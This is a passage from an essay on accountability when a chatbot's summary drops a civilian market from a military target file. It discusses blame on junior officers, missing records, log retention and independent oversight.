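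In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest another remedy, "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. Accepting blame in advance does not make a person deserve it, and a criminal court should not convict a general for a mistake the general could not have prevented. But the idea has some appeal as an administrative rule, because a senior officer who had to sign for a chatbot's use in target files, and who would lose the command if it went badly wrong, would probably ask for test results first.

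### Blame for the nearest human

The opposite danger is punishing someone who had little control over what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Bo cites related research on aviation, where automated systems took over more and more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

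The officer who asked for the summary is an obvious person to hold responsible, because their name is on the message to the analyst and the mistake is easy to explain to a newspaper. But the officer's chief may reject any document that staff have not put through AI. The software may have carried no warning about omissions, and the day's target list may have left the officer fourteen minutes to read material that takes half an hour. Bo mentions the "forced error", a mistake that a person really does make but that earlier decisions made inevitable. If most officers in the same position would have made the same mistake, punishing one will not prevent others from making it.

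Defenders of the existing law reply that it already places responsibility on commanders and states. This is largely correct on paper, because the law of war puts its main duties on those who plan and decide on attacks, and the state is responsible for all of them. In practice, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a claim against a state requires a court that will hear it. Internal discipline requires neither, so it is the most likely consequence. It falls most easily on junior staff, and the commander usually has a say in who investigates.

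Blaming someone at the bottom of a hierarchy is sometimes fair. An officer who had two free hours and a clear instruction to read the reports, but used the chatbot out of convenience, deserves a good part of the blame. To distinguish that officer from one who had fourteen minutes, an inquiry needs to know how much time the officer had, what instructions they had received and what they saw on the screen.

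### Informal use and the missing record

A system built for targeting normally comes with a contract, a test report, a manual and a list of authorised users, which an inquiry can use. Informal use of an assistant may leave none of these records, and text pasted from it may not show where it came from. There is also no approved purpose to judge the use by, so the developer can call it unintended, the command can call it unauthorised, and the officer can fairly say that nobody had forbidden it.

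Chatbots also contribute through small, separate tasks. A chatbot may have shortened the reports in one conversation, translated an intercepted message in another, and tidied the final brief in a third. It could have removed the reference to the market in any of them. An investigator who has only the finished file cannot tell which conversation removed it, or whether an analyst deleted it instead.

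Inquiries into strikes take months, and the command may replace the model more than once in that time. Testing the current version may reveal nothing about the one the officer used.

A language model's log can preserve its inputs and outputs, but it does not contain a readable reason for leaving out the market. If investigators ask the model why it left the market out, it will generate a plausible explanation the same way it generates everything else. Scharf and Bazzy suggest that investigators would rely on "black box" data as an objective account of an AI system's internal operations, but a language model's log is too limited for that. The following records would be more useful.

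| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The full request and every document attached to it | Whether the model received the seventh report, and whether the wording steered it towards armed activity |
| The complete answer before anyone edited it | Whether the model or a person removed the market |
| The material and hidden instructions that the integrator's software added | Whether the software cut off or filtered a report |
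| The exact model version and its settings | Which system to test again |
| A label in the target file that links to the conversation | Which later decisions relied on the summary |
| A list of who opened the original reports, and for how long | Whether anyone checked |
| The number of targets and staff on that shift | Whether checking was feasible |
| Earlier test results, complaints and warnings | What the command and the companies knew about the risk |

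With the first four, investigators could run the same request again, perhaps a hundred times, and compare the answers. If 60 of the 100 summaries omit the market, the failure was typical of the model, and modest testing beforehand would have revealed it. That would favour the officer and count against the developer or the command that skipped the tests. If only one summary omits the market, the officer was unlucky, and it is more useful to ask why nobody checked. Even if all 100 mention it, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 percent, so the test would not prove that the logged answer was forged.

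Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each target involves ten two-page reports, the text comes to about 60 kilobytes. At 1,000 targets a day, a year of requests would take around 22 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. The models are far larger, but a command needs only one copy of each version. If the developer will not hand over a copy, the contract could require it to keep one.

None of this helps if officers paste text from a private account, because the command's log will have no entry for it. A rule that every passage in a target file must have a named source would at least show which passages lack one. Before the strike, the analyst could then ask where the paragraph on civilians came from, while the answer could still prevent a death.

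Families and courts would also need someone outside the command to be able to see the records. Shoker and Dorsey call for independent oversight with the power to audit both the software and how people use it. They would also reverse the burden of proof, so that before deploying such a system, a state must show that people can use it lawfully. Under that rule, the command in the compound case would have had to test the assistant on files with a market in them before any officer relied on it. The families would not have to reconstruct a deleted conversation to show that the command had failed to do so.
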